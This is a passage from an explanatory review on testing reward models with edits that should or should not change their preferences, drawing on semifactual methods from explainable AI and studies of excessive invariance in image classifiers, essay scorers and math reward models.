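(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 edits, p is 4.9%, close to the rule of three's 5%. For a single edit, p is 95%, so one non-flip establishes very little. To bring the limit down to 1%, the researcher needs about 300 edits without a flip.

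The calculation assumes that the edits are independent and share one flip probability, but 60 edits can easily violate this. If the researcher makes 15 edits to each of four chosen responses, the 60 results share only four margins. In the extreme case where each response's edits all give the same result, the researcher effectively has four observations, and the upper limit is 53%. Sixty comparisons with one edit each would be a much better design.

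The limit also applies only to the kinds of comparisons and edits the researcher sampled. If one language model wrote all the edits, and it always removes friendliness by deleting the greeting, then 60 non-flips are weak evidence that adding sarcasm wouldn't cause a flip. If the sampled comparisons had wide margins, the flip rate may be higher on closer ones. The limit also doesn't apply when someone searches for edits that cause flips. Training a chatbot involves a search of this kind, since it makes high-scoring responses more common, including ones that a random sample would rarely contain.

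A researcher who tests many attributes needs a further correction. If 60 edits for each of 15 attributes produce no flips, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate for any single attribute is 4.9%. For all 15 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be about 9%.

Retraining the reward model can make the result out of date. *DynaCF* measures each comparison's sensitivity to surface changes and gives the most sensitive comparisons less weight in training. With measurements taken only before training, the model scored 66.4 on the benchmark RM-Bench, below the 69.0 from ordinary training. Repeating the measurements throughout training raised the score to 73.1, evidently because the model's sensitivities changed as it learned.

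Even a perfectly sampled set of edits bounds only the flip rate. When a report finds zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part. If every margin is above 1.5, a preference test will miss a one-point deduction on all 60 edits.

### Guarantees for whole regions

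Sampling always leaves some inputs untested. An alternative is to look for a region of inputs in which the output stays the same. The credit example comes from such a method. Dandl and colleagues search for the largest "box" around an input in which every prediction stays within a range the user has chosen. The box consists of an interval for each numerical feature and a set of allowed values for each categorical one. One box represents many "even if" statements, including statements about several features at once.

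For a reward model, the chosen range would determine which invariance the box describes. If the user allowed any score of at least 0.5, the box for the egg answer would contain versions that still beat or tie with B. With only scores between 1.9 and 2.1 allowed, it would contain versions that score almost the same as A.

These boxes do not strictly guarantee an unchanged prediction, because Dandl and colleagues check each box at a finite number of points and may miss areas where the prediction changes. Checking more points improved the boxes but took about 57,000 additional predictions on average. Finding the largest box is also NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

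*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results that show a similar difficulty for neural networks. For a common type of network with yes-or-no inputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input at least a given distance away has the same outcome. Deciding whether a small set of features fixes the outcome, whatever values the remaining features take, belongs to a class that is probably harder still. A single example can confirm that a distant input has the same outcome, but a claim that certain features fix the outcome has to hold for every setting of the others, as a claim of invariance does. These are worst-case results, and Artelt and colleagues note that approximate methods often find useful explanations anyway.

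Free text presents a more basic problem. A customer's age can range from 19 to 22, but no obvious interval of sentences lies between a friendly answer and a blunt one. Dandl and colleagues leave text to future research. One workaround is to turn sentences into vectors of numbers and prove that a network gives the same output throughout a region of the vector space. But Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region correspond to real sentences, so the proof mostly covers inputs that nobody could write.

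The region may also contain sentences that should get a different output. Casadio and colleagues describe a network that recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a human. A language model asked to rephrase such a question produced one about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If that sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

Another approach counts changed words or word fragments, known as tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) describes guarantees that a text classifier's output will stay the same however someone, including an attacker, replaces up to d tokens. For a reward model, such a guarantee would often be undesirable. Changing "ten minutes" to "two minutes" may replace only one token, so a reward model whose preference was guaranteed to survive every one-token change would miss that error. The guarantee would be useful only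 if it covered harmless replacements and excluded harmful ones, and counting tokens does not distinguish the two.

### Whether the preference should have changed

An unchanged preference is neither good nor bad until someone decides whether the edit ought to have changed it. This gives four possible results:

| | The preference stays | The preference flips |
|---|---|---|
| **It should stay** | Correct: "around ten minutes" still beats B | Oversensitivity: deleting an exclamation mark makes A lose to B |
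| **It should flip** | Missed change: "five minutes" still beats B | Correct: "two minutes" loses to B |

To fill in the rows, the researcher needs a reference judgement, from people or a trusted procedure, of whether A′ is a better answer than B. The original label is not enough, because it applies to A and B. Five minutes is too short for a firm yolk, so a reasonable judge would probably prefer B's vague but harmless advice to the five-minute answer. Jiang and colleagues did not collect such judgements for their edited comparisons, but they suggest that people or a language model could supply them in future work.

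This judgement shows whether the preference is right, but not whether the score changed as it should. The answer with the insult still recommends the right time, so people may well prefer it to B, and the unchanged preference belongs in the "correct" cell. But the insult made the answer worse, and the reward model raised its score. To catch this error, the researcher needs a second reference judgement, on whether A′ is better than, worse than or as good as the original, A. The score should rise if A′ is better, fall if it is worse, and stay the same if it is as good.

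The second judgement also separates two kinds of missed change. The five-minute answer is worse than A, and its score fell from 2.0 to 1.0, so the reward model penalised the error, but too lightly to reverse the preference. If the score had stayed at 2.0, the model would have failed to detect the error. The preference should have flipped in both cases, but a developer might fix the first by giving errors more weight, while in the second the model still has to learn to detect them.

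*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses people's preferences as a reference in defining a faulty flip. The reward model must agree with people about the original pair, then switch its preference after an edit that keeps the substance of both responses and leaves people's preference unchanged. One example asks when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The edit gives the better answer a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and gives the worse answer a reassurance. The dates stay the same, so the preference should not change. But a needless warning arguably makes an answer somewhat worse, so a small drop in its score would be reasonable, and only a drop large enough to help reverse the preference is a clear fault.

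The reward model must start out in agreement with people, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If it was wrong to prefer A, that preference can still survive a harmless edit. Flips do not show which preferences were wrong to begin with, either. Jiang and colleagues separated the comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the human label from those in which it did not. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, they found counterfactuals for both responses in 71% of the first group and 67% of the second. The differences on the other two datasets were also small compared with the variation between runs.

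Reference judgements can be unreliable too. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and participants noticed only 9% of the time. Their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels in just 56% of cases. Comparing an edited answer with the original may be easier, because the two differ in only one respect, but a researcher should still ask several people about each edit. For some edits, the researcher can use a trusted procedure instead, such as checking a sum with a calculator or looking up in a cookbook whether five minutes gives a firm yolk.

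## How to choose the edit: methods from explainable AI

An unchanged preference is more informative after a large edit than after a small one, but Jiang and colleagues did not search for large edits that leave the preference unchanged. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable, have long searched for such changes. Most of their methods work on tables in which each row is a case, such as a loan application, and each column is a feature, such as income. A model assigns each case to a class, such as "approved".

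### The smallest flip and the largest non-flip

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant a $70,000 loan but would have approved $68,000. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that a request for $5,000 would have succeeded, but they would learn much more from hearing that $68,000 would have, because they would otherwise not know whether they could have borrowed $60,000. A good counterfactual is therefore usually the smallest change that flips the decision.

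Suppose the model refuses another applicant $70,000 and would have refused even $10,000. Aryal and Keane use this case to show why a good semifactual usually makes the largest change that leaves the decision the same. "Even if you had asked for $69,000" would be true but almost useless, while the applicant can learn from "even if you had asked for $10,000" that the amount was probably not the main obstacle.

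Let x be the original case, x′ the changed one, h the model's decision and d a measure of distance. The two searches are then

- counterfactual: minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- semifactual: maximise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = h(x).

If only one feature can change, and in only one direction, both searches usually end at the same boundary. For the borrower who could have had a loan of $65,000 but not $70,000, the largest semifactual is just below the bank's limit and the smallest counterfactual is just above it. When several features can change, the counterfactual search tends to pick those that need only a small change to flip the decision. The semifactual search tends to pick those that can change a great deal without flipping it, so it is the search needed to find features that have little or no effect on the model's decision.

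A large semifactual can also imply many smaller ones, but only if increasing the feature always pushes the model's decision in the same direction. If smaller loans are never harder to get, a refusal at $10,000 implies a refusal at every amount from $10,000 to $70,000. But a bank that also penalizes very small loans might refuse $10,000 and approve $40,000.

Artelt and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a semifactual, partly because two aims conflict. A semifactual should differ greatly from the original case, but in few features so that people can follow the change. A case that differs in every feature may be very distant, but it doesn't show which differences didn't affect the model's output.

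### Searching among past cases

The early methods did not edit anything. They searched past cases with the same outcome for one that made a stronger argument than the case at hand. Suppose a medical system recommends discharging a patient with a moderate temperature. In 2004, Doyle and colleagues proposed justifying such a decision with a past patient who had a much higher temperature and still went home. As Aryal and Keane describe it, the method retrieves the most similar past cases and ranks them by their utility as explanations:

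utility(q, x, c) = Σ w_f · ξ(q_f, x_f, c), summed over the features f

Here q is the current case, x is a past case, c is the class they share, and w_f is the weight of feature f. The function ξ measures how much the difference in that feature strengthens the argument. Someone had to write a separate ξ by hand for each feature and class, and Doyle and colleagues had to redefine these functions halfway through one of their user tests.

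Cummins and Bridge removed the need for hand-written utilities in 2006. Their method, KLEOR, starts from the nearest unlike neighbour, n, which is the most similar past case with the opposite outcome. It then looks for a case that resembles n but has the same outcome as q. The method has three variants:

| Variant | Rule for choosing x from the cases in q's class |
|---|---|
| Sim-Miss | maximise Sim(x, n) |
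| Global-Sim | maximise Sim(x, n), provided that Sim(q, x) > Sim(q, n) |
| Attr-Sim | maximise Sim(x, n) plus the number of features on which x is more similar to q than n is |

Sim measures similarity. Sim-Miss may choose a case that is close to n but very far from q. Global-Sim excludes cases that are further from q than n is, and Attr-Sim makes a similar comparison for each feature.

The local-region method, which Nugent and colleagues published in 2009, does not single out an opposite case. It fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the cases around q. From q's neighbours in the same class, it then chooses the one to which the regression gives the lowest probability of belonging to that class:

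x* = argmin LR(x)

KLEOR and the local-region method both look for a case that only just keeps its outcome. For a reward model, the equivalent would be an edited answer that barely beats its competitor. If the original answer won by a comfortable margin, the edit must have removed most of that margin. Searching for semifactuals near the boundary therefore tends to find changes that the model is sensitive to, which makes it a poor way to look for invariances.

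### Most Distant Neighbours

Aryal and Keane added a simple method of their own in 2023, called Most Distant Neighbours. For each feature f, it scores past cases in the same class by how many features they share with q and how far they differ from it on f:

score(x) = (features shared with q) / (all features) + (difference on f) / (largest difference on f)

The method scores cases with higher and lower values of f separately, repeats this for every feature, and keeps the case with the highest score overall. Suppose the bank approved an applicant for $20,000 and wants a semifactual about the loan amount. It has three approved customers to choose from:

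| | Loan | Income | Age | Credit score | Score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | $20,000 | $50,000 | 35 | 550 | | |
| Customer 1 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 35 | 550 | 0.75 + 0.22 = 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Customer 2 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 35 | 700 | 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Customer 3 | $65,000 | $90,000 | 52 | 700 | 0 + 1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |

The largest difference in loan amount is $45,000, so Customer 1's difference of $10,000 contributes 0.22. The original score selects Customer 2, who borrowed much more and shares two of the applicant's four features.

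But Customer 2 also has a better credit score, so this case doesn't show that the bank would have lent $50,000 to someone with a score of 550. Only Customer 1's case supports a claim about the loan amount alone, and that claim covers just an extra $10,000.

The original formula often selected cases that differed in many features, so Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, revised it to divide the score by the number of features that differ. This favors smaller changes, which are easier to interpret, and moves Customer 1 to the top.

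A researcher who can edit a case does not face quite the same trade-off. The bank could enter $50,000 in the applicant's own record, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again. Text editing offers the same advantage if the rewriting model can change one attribute without changing the others.

### Generating new cases

Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, moved from past cases to generated images. Their method, PIECE, explains image classifiers such as one that recognises handwritten digits. It has three steps:

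1. PIECE takes the classifier's internal features for the image and finds values that would be unusual in the opposite class, meaning that they would occur there with a probability below 0.05.
2. It replaces these values with their expected values in the opposite class, starting with the most unusual. It makes only replacements that push the classifier towards that class.
3. An image generator turns the altered features, x′, back into a picture. PIECE searches for the generator input z that minimises ‖C(G(z)) − x′‖², where G produces an image and C extracts the classifier's features from it.

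To produce a semifactual, PIECE stops replacing values just before the classification flips. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, the classifier still labels a 9 as a 9 even though its loop is so open that it looks like a 4.

These methods measure how far a case has moved, but not whether anyone cares about the change. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, proposed maximising "gain", the benefit of the change to the user. A successful loan applicant might like to know that the bank would still lend if they worked fewer hours. Longer hours might be an equally large change, but for most people the gain would be negative. If a is the user's action and x′ is the resulting case, then

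gain(x, a) = payoff(δ(x, x′))

where δ lists the differences between x and x′. Someone has to specify which differences benefit the user. The resulting case also includes knock-on effects, so a cut in working hours might reduce income too.

Kenny and Huang's algorithm, S-GEN, suggests m actions at once by maximising

(1/m) Σ plausibility(x, aᵢ) × gain(x, aᵢ) + γ × diversity

The positive outcome must also hold under small further changes to each suggested case. Because the formula multiplies gain by plausibility, a huge gain counts for little if the case is unrealistic. In tests on three datasets without a causal model, S-GEN beat three adapted methods on gain, plausibility, robustness and diversity. But these tests measured gain only as distance from the original case, so they show that S-GEN can find large changes but not whether those changes benefit anyone.

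A developer looking for blind spots in a reward model could define an edit's payoff as how much worse people find the edited answer. They could then search for the edit with the highest payoff that leaves the model's preference unchanged.

### What makes a semifactual good

Aryal and Keane's 2023 survey sets out six requirements. A good semifactual should

- change some facts but not the outcome;
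- change few features, ideally one;
- describe a plausible case;
- be convincing even though it is surprising;
- alter people's view of what the feature causes;
- not mislead.

The last requirement is that the changed feature should not be a proxy for another, the result should hold under small disturbances, and other things should be equal. Aryal and Keane doubted that any existing method met all six requirements.

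They then compared five methods: the three KLEOR variants, the local-region method and Most Distant Neighbours. They used seven tabular datasets on subjects such as credit and diabetes, each with between 392 and 39,239 cases, and took each case in turn as the one to explain. Most Distant Neighbours ranked first on three of six measures, with the local-region method close behind. One of those three measures was Most Distant Neighbours' own scoring formula, which gave it an obvious advantage. In three datasets, every semifactual it chose fell into the worst of three bands for the number of features changed.

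In their 2024 study, Aryal and Keane asked whether counterfactuals are good guides to semifactuals. They compared four methods that use a counterfactual as a guide with four that do not, again on seven datasets:

| Guided by a counterfactual | Not guided |
|---|---|
| KLEOR (Attr-Sim) | Local-region |
| PIECE, adapted for tables | Most Distant Neighbours, revised |
| C2C-VAE, which blends the case with one from the opposite class | S-GEN |
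| DiCE, a counterfactual method with a modified objective | DSER, built to explain why a model declines to make a prediction |

The five measures were distance from the original, plausibility, stability under small disturbances, number of features changed, and how easily the result could be confused with a case from the opposite class. Guided and unguided methods alternated in the average rankings, with Most Distant Neighbours first, C2C-VAE second and the local-region method third. This suggests that guidance is not essential, since the guided methods should otherwise have filled the top places.

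No method did well on every measure. Most Distant Neighbours was best at avoiding confusion with the opposite class but only fourth on distance. C2C-VAE was the most stable and came second on distance, but it changed the most features. DSER was best or joint best at changing few features on six of the seven datasets, but it moved the least distance on all seven. An average rank hides these trade-offs, so a researcher should choose a method by the property that matters most for the test.

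To generate edits for reward models, Jiang and colleagues instructed their rewriting model to flip the preference and kept the failures as semifactuals. The result shows that, at least on tabular data, a search for good semifactuals does not have to start from a flip. Methods that selected real cases also gave more plausible semifactuals than methods that generated new cases, so relying on a language model to write every edit may make the edits less plausible.

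### Naming the feature that keeps the outcome in place

Aryal and Keane's 2026 method, Informative Semi-Factuals, adds a reason to the "even if" statement. For example, a borrower learns that the bank would still have lent $65,000 and that their credit score is the reason.

The method follows a path from the original case, at t = 0, to the semifactual, at t = 1. At each point, φ_j(t) is the estimated contribution of feature j to keeping the decision as it is. The trend for a feature is its net change along the path:

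T_j = φ_j(1) − φ_j(0)

A semifactual that changes feature k is informative if it meets two conditions:

- **Weakening:** T_k < ε, where ε is a negative threshold, so the changed feature's support for the decision falls.
- **Strengthening:** support from some other feature rises, and the method names the one with the largest rise, j* = argmax T_j over all j ≠ k.

Suppose that as the loan amount rises from $20,000 to $65,000, its contribution towards approval falls from 0.20 to 0.05, while the credit score's contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and the income's from 0.10 to 0.12. The trends are −0.15, +0.10 and +0.02, so the method selects the credit score, even though the score itself stayed at 550.

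To find candidates, the algorithm maximises the change in feature k and minimises changes in all the others, keeping only plausible cases with the original outcome. It then creates ten intermediate cases between the original and each candidate and estimates every feature's contribution with SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its features. It measures the trend in these contributions with Kendall's tau, the statistic Jiang and colleagues used to compare rankings, and requires a value below −0.3 for the changed feature. Because tau measures only how consistently a contribution falls, a tiny but steady decline can pass as easily as a large one.

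The method looks for the seesaw pattern that Aryal and Keane found in 89% of good semifactuals (86% to 92% across the seven datasets). These figures would be more persuasive alongside the rate for random pairs of cases from the same class, because some datasets have 20 or more features, and at least one of them may well gain influence along almost any path.

Aryal and Keane tested the algorithm on about 38,000 cases from five datasets. In four of the datasets, nearly all its semifactuals showed the seesaw pattern, and in all five it produced the pattern more often than the best results from eight existing methods. Since the algorithm selects for the pattern, this mainly confirms that it works as designed. The comparison on other measures is stronger evidence of quality. The algorithm changed fewer features and kept cases more clearly within their original class on all five datasets, and did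 better on distance and plausibility on most of them.

The 2026 paper also departs from the 2023 requirement that other things be equal. Aryal and Keane now argue that counterfactuals rely on this assumption, while semifactuals seem to lead people to look for hidden factors. The two positions are easier to reconcile if "equal" refers to the values of the other features, because the borrower's credit score can stay at 550 while its influence on the decision grows. But the 2023 requirement also ruled out dependence on subtle interactions between features. Read strictly, it would probably disqualify most of the semifactuals that showed the seesaw pattern.

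### Moving parallel to the boundary

A semifactual can keep its outcome even though the model reacted strongly to the change. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, proposed a stricter kind of example that excludes many such cases. An alterfactual is a version a of the original case x that

maximises d(x, a) subject to d(a, B) = d(x, B) and M(a) = M(x)

where B is the decision boundary and M(x) is the model's decision. The case moves as far as possible while staying equally far from the boundary, so in a simple diagram it moves parallel to it. The corresponding statement is "no matter what": no matter what the applicant's gender, the decision would have been the same.

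For a reward model, the boundary in a comparison is r(B), where B is now the rejected response, and the margin can serve as the distance from it. An alterfactual keeps that distance fixed, so it would be the largest edit to A that leaves its score unchanged, with r(A′) = r(A). Of the searches described here, this comes closest to a search for invariances. It would exclude both the five-minute egg answer, which lost a point, and the insult that gained 0.6.

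Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, built a working version for images. They trained a generator to produce realistic pictures that looked as different as possible from the original but kept its class and stayed at about the same distance from an approximation of the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier distinguished ankle boots from sneakers, and it gave 96.2% of the alterfactuals the intended class. The generator changed features such as the colour of the shoe and the width of the boot's shaft.

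Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance does not prove that every altered feature is irrelevant. Two relevant changes can cancel each other out. Testing each change separately would reveal this.

The closest tested method for text is NoMatterXAI, from Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *NoMatterXAI*. It works on classifiers that label text as, for example, toxic or harmless. The method first removes each word in turn to see how much the classifier's confidence drops. Starting with the least important words, it then replaces words with opposites, such as "republicans" with "democrats". It keeps a replacement only if

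- the label stays the same;
- the confidence stays within five percentage points of the original;
- a separate model rates the new text as at least 0.8 similar to the original.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three classifiers and four datasets and found alterfactuals for roughly 70% to 95% of texts. On average, confidence moved by less than one percentage point. Deleting unimportant words succeeded more often, but the resulting text was much less natural.

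They also tested the method when it could replace only gender words. It found fewer alterfactuals for classifiers that scored higher on a separate measure of gender bias, with a correlation of −0.7 or stronger. This suggests that the share of edits that barely change a model's output can track how invariant the model is. The result depends on the limit on how much confidence can change, because a label can stay the same even when confidence drops sharply.

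### From tables to text

A researcher could apply the largest-change principle to a reward model by changing one attribute in steps of growing strength. Take the reward model that scored the egg answer at 2.0 and its competitor at 0.5, and suppose it gives these scores as the cooking time gets worse:

| Time recommended | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| ten minutes | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| eight minutes | 1.7 | 1.2 |
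| five minutes | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| three minutes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| two minutes | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The largest semifactual in the table is the three-minute answer, where the preference holds even though three minutes is far too short for a firm yolk. The falling scores show, however, that the model detects the error. Suppose the answer also recommends a pinch of salt, and the researcher raises this to a spoonful, a cup and a kilogram. If the score stays at 2.0, the model appears insensitive to the amount of salt, at least in this answer. Scoring every step is worthwhile because a preference could flip at one strength and return at a greater one.

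The researcher could also identify what keeps the three-minute answer ahead. Suppose bluntness lowers the score by 0.6 at any cooking time. A blunt ten-minute answer would still win, but a blunt three-minute answer would lose, so the friendly tone decides the result only after the error has removed most of the margin. The tone's effect on the score is the same in both cases, whereas in the seesaw pattern the other feature's contribution grows. The researcher can tell the two patterns apart by scoring the combined edits.

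The size of an edit is harder to measure in text than in a table, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to the change in meaning. Distances between word vectors, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words, are also unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues found a distance of 3.9 between "pretty" and "ugly", 1.3 between "republicans" and "democrats", and 0.4 between "Monday" and "Tuesday". Some attributes have a natural scale, such as minutes or grams. For others, such as rudeness, people could rank the edited versions by strength.

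The wording has to remain natural at every step, or the reward model may react to clumsy writing instead of the attribute. Software can check fluency by measuring how predictable the text is to a language model, but this will not catch every problem. For example, one of NoMatterXAI's edits changed a complaint that a comment "makes no sense and is incoherent" to say that it "makes no sense and is coherent", which is grammatical but contradicts itself.

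Research on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, suggests a further criterion. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) presents one algorithm that searches for alternative pasts with the same outcome and another that searches for alternative futures. One of the paper's criteria for choosing an alternative is that the agent would be likely to reach it through its own choices. A researcher testing a reward model could similarly favour edits that resemble the chatbot's own answers, since training acts only on those.

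Many of these methods have not been tested on text. Aryal and Keane evaluated KLEOR, the local-region method and Most Distant Neighbours on tables, and Kenny and Huang did the same for gain. Informative Semi-Factuals also works on tables, and Aryal and Keane leave even images to future research. A text version would need a list of attributes, a way to vary each one smoothly, and an estimate of each attribute's contribution to the score. NoMatterXAI works on text, but Nguyen and colleagues tested it on classifiers that label one text at a time, not on reward models that score answers to a prompt.

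## Edits that should change the preference and do not

A flipped preference can only reveal something that a reward model responds to. If the model misses a factual error, the preference stays the same, so developers have to look for such errors among the unchanged preferences. An unchanged preference is a failure only if the edit should have changed it. Researchers found failures of this kind in image classifiers and essay scorers before anyone ran "even if" tests on reward models.

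### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

The image research is now history, but the problem it uncovered applies to reward models too. In the 2010s, most work on classifier errors looked for tiny changes that people would not notice but that altered the classifier's label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite failure. Let D(x) be the classifier's label for an image x, and o(x) the label from an "oracle", such as a human judge. A changed image x* then exposes

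- excessive sensitivity if D(x*) ≠ D(x) although o(x*) = o(x);
- excessive invariance if D(x*) = D(x) although o(x*) ≠ o(x).

To find cases of excessive invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that they could run backwards. For each image, the classifier's last layer held 1,000 numbers that determined the probabilities of 1,000 categories, and many more that it did not use. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to get a picture. The picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. The classifier's error rate of 29.5% was close to that of standard networks, so the result was not due to an unusually poor model. The researchers also found a similar failure in a conventional network.

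Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy, the usual training penalty for classifiers. It pushes a network to predict the right label, but once a few features are enough for that, it doesn't push the network to use the others. The Bradley–Terry penalty is also a form of cross-entropy, so the argument plausibly extends to reward models. If tone and length are enough to identify most winning responses, training does little to make the model's scores depend on whether the facts are right.

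Training a model to ignore harmless changes can also make it more likely to ignore changes that matter, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Developers had trained classifiers to keep the same label under every change up to some numerical size ε. But numerical size is a poor guide to what people see. Altering 20 pixels turned one image of a 3 into a 5, while much larger changes can leave a digit recognisable. Too small an ε may therefore leave the classifier reacting to harmless changes, while too large an ε teaches it to ignore changes that turn one digit into another.

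Tramèr and colleagues wrote an algorithm to make such changes. It took an image, searched for pictures of other digits, shifted and rotated these slightly, chose the closest match, and altered the original towards it within a set limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

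One of the classifiers they tested was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of this size. It agreed with people on only 63% of the automatic edits and 12% of the manual ones. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the original label was still correct after the change. A separate test limited the number of changed pixels. In that test, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 80% of the successful edits, while five classifiers with defences against small changes agreed on 27% to 58%.

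A developer who trains a reward model to ignore tone or formatting runs the same risk if some of the edits assumed to be harmless also change the content. The trade-off comes from a poor definition of "harmless", so a better definition should ease it. When Tramèr and colleagues added slightly shifted and rotated digits to the training data, the classifiers agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary classifier.

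### Essay scorers with both faults

Automatic essay scorers are a closer precedent, because they also turn a text into a number. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them on school essays written for eight exam tasks. An overstable scorer barely reacts to large changes in an essay, and an oversensitive one reacts strongly to small changes.

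All three scorers were overstable. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed the scores by 10%, 2% and 3% on average, and about half of the essays whose scores changed scored higher after the shuffle. Adding a false statement to the start of one essay changed its three scores from 24, 18 and 21 out of 30 to 25, 18 and 22.

Singla and colleagues estimated how much each word in an essay contributed to its score, then deleted the least important words first. Deleting 40% of the words this way changed one scorer's results by less than 1%. In an earlier study that chose the words differently, deleting a similar number lowered the same scorer's results by 20%. Edits that target what a model ignores can therefore reveal failures to respond that less targeted edits miss.

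The scorers were also oversensitive. Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised one scorer's result for every essay on one task, by half of the full scale on average. Singla and colleagues attribute the overstability to a few words determining the score, whatever their context. They think the scorers were oversensitive because they had learned from their training essays that certain words tended to accompany a particular score. The same scorers had both faults, so finding that a model is oversensitive does not rule out overstability.

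Two experts in language testing provided the reference judgements by comparing edited essays with the originals and saying whether the score should rise, fall or stay the same. Both always said that the score should fall for every overstability test except the one that replaced words with similar ones, for which they said so in 78% of cases. They also wanted a small deduction for the three-word additions, which had instead produced large increases.

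### Removing, swapping and changing the question

Changing the prompt can also make a response wrong, even if the response itself stays the same. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses such changes to test how much reward models for mathematics rely on the question.

Xu and colleagues tested two models from Skywork and two based on Llama 3.1. These reward models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and learned from solutions labelled correct or incorrect instead of from comparisons. One of the Llama models is an outcome reward model, which scores a whole solution. The other three are process reward models, which score every step, and Xu and colleagues used the last step's score.

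Suppose the question is "A farmer fills 12 boxes with 6 eggs each. How many eggs is that?" and the solution is "12 × 6 = 72, so there are 72 eggs." Xu and colleagues made three kinds of edit to the question:

- They removed it, so the reward model saw only the solution. They call this truncation, although nothing of the question remained.
- They swapped it for another question, perhaps one about the speed of a train.
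- They replaced its numbers with random ones, so that the farmer might fill 15 boxes with 8 eggs each.

They also shortened the solution by removing the first half of its steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

The first experiment used the smaller Skywork model and 32 solutions to each question from four sets of maths problems. For each edit, Xu and colleagues measured the absolute change in the score. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Swapping it changed them more, and replacing its numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Removing every step but the answer also had a large effect. Xu and colleagues present these results as graphs of the distributions, without averages.

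They then checked whether the edits changed the ranking of 4 to 32 solutions to the same question. Of the edits they tested, removing the question changed the ranking least. They did not run this test with new numbers.

The last experiment measured the practical effect. A language model wrote several solutions to each question, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. With eight solutions to choose from, the average accuracy on four sets of problems was as follows:

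| Reward model | No reward model | Original question | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama, outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, process | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues describe the loss from removing the question as minor, but it looks larger when compared with the accuracy the reward model adds. The Llama outcome model raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so it kept about 71% of its gain. The Llama process model kept about 77%. The Skywork models added only about two points with the question, which is too little to estimate reliably what share they kept. The smaller Skywork model did better without the question on two of the four sets of problems.

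### What the missing question shows

Xu and colleagues conclude from these results that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people had assumed. The reward models would have ranked the solutions in much the same way even if the question had been missing, but it does not follow that they ignore the question when it is there.

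Changing 12 boxes to 15 gives the best evidence that the reward model does use the question. If it didn't, this edit would have left the score unchanged, but it had the largest effect of the three. A model can do without an input and still be influenced by it, just as a driver who knows the route doesn't need a map but will hesitate if the map shows a different road.

One explanation is that the solution repeats much of the question. Anyone who reads "12 × 6 = 72, so there are 72 eggs" can guess roughly what the question was. Many mistakes, such as 12 × 6 = 74, are also visible without the question. A human marker without the question sheet might therefore rank the solutions in nearly the same order, but this would not show that the marker ignores questions when they are available.

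Another possibility is that the reward model behaves differently when the question is missing. It probably saw few solutions without questions in training, so it may rely on general signs of quality that affect its score less when it has a question to check against. The experiment cannot distinguish this from the first explanation.

The absolute change in score also doesn't show whether the score rose or fell, and its size depends on the original score. A solution that scores near zero can't fall much when its question changes. The large effects on GSM8K may partly reflect the number of correct, high-scoring solutions to these easier problems.

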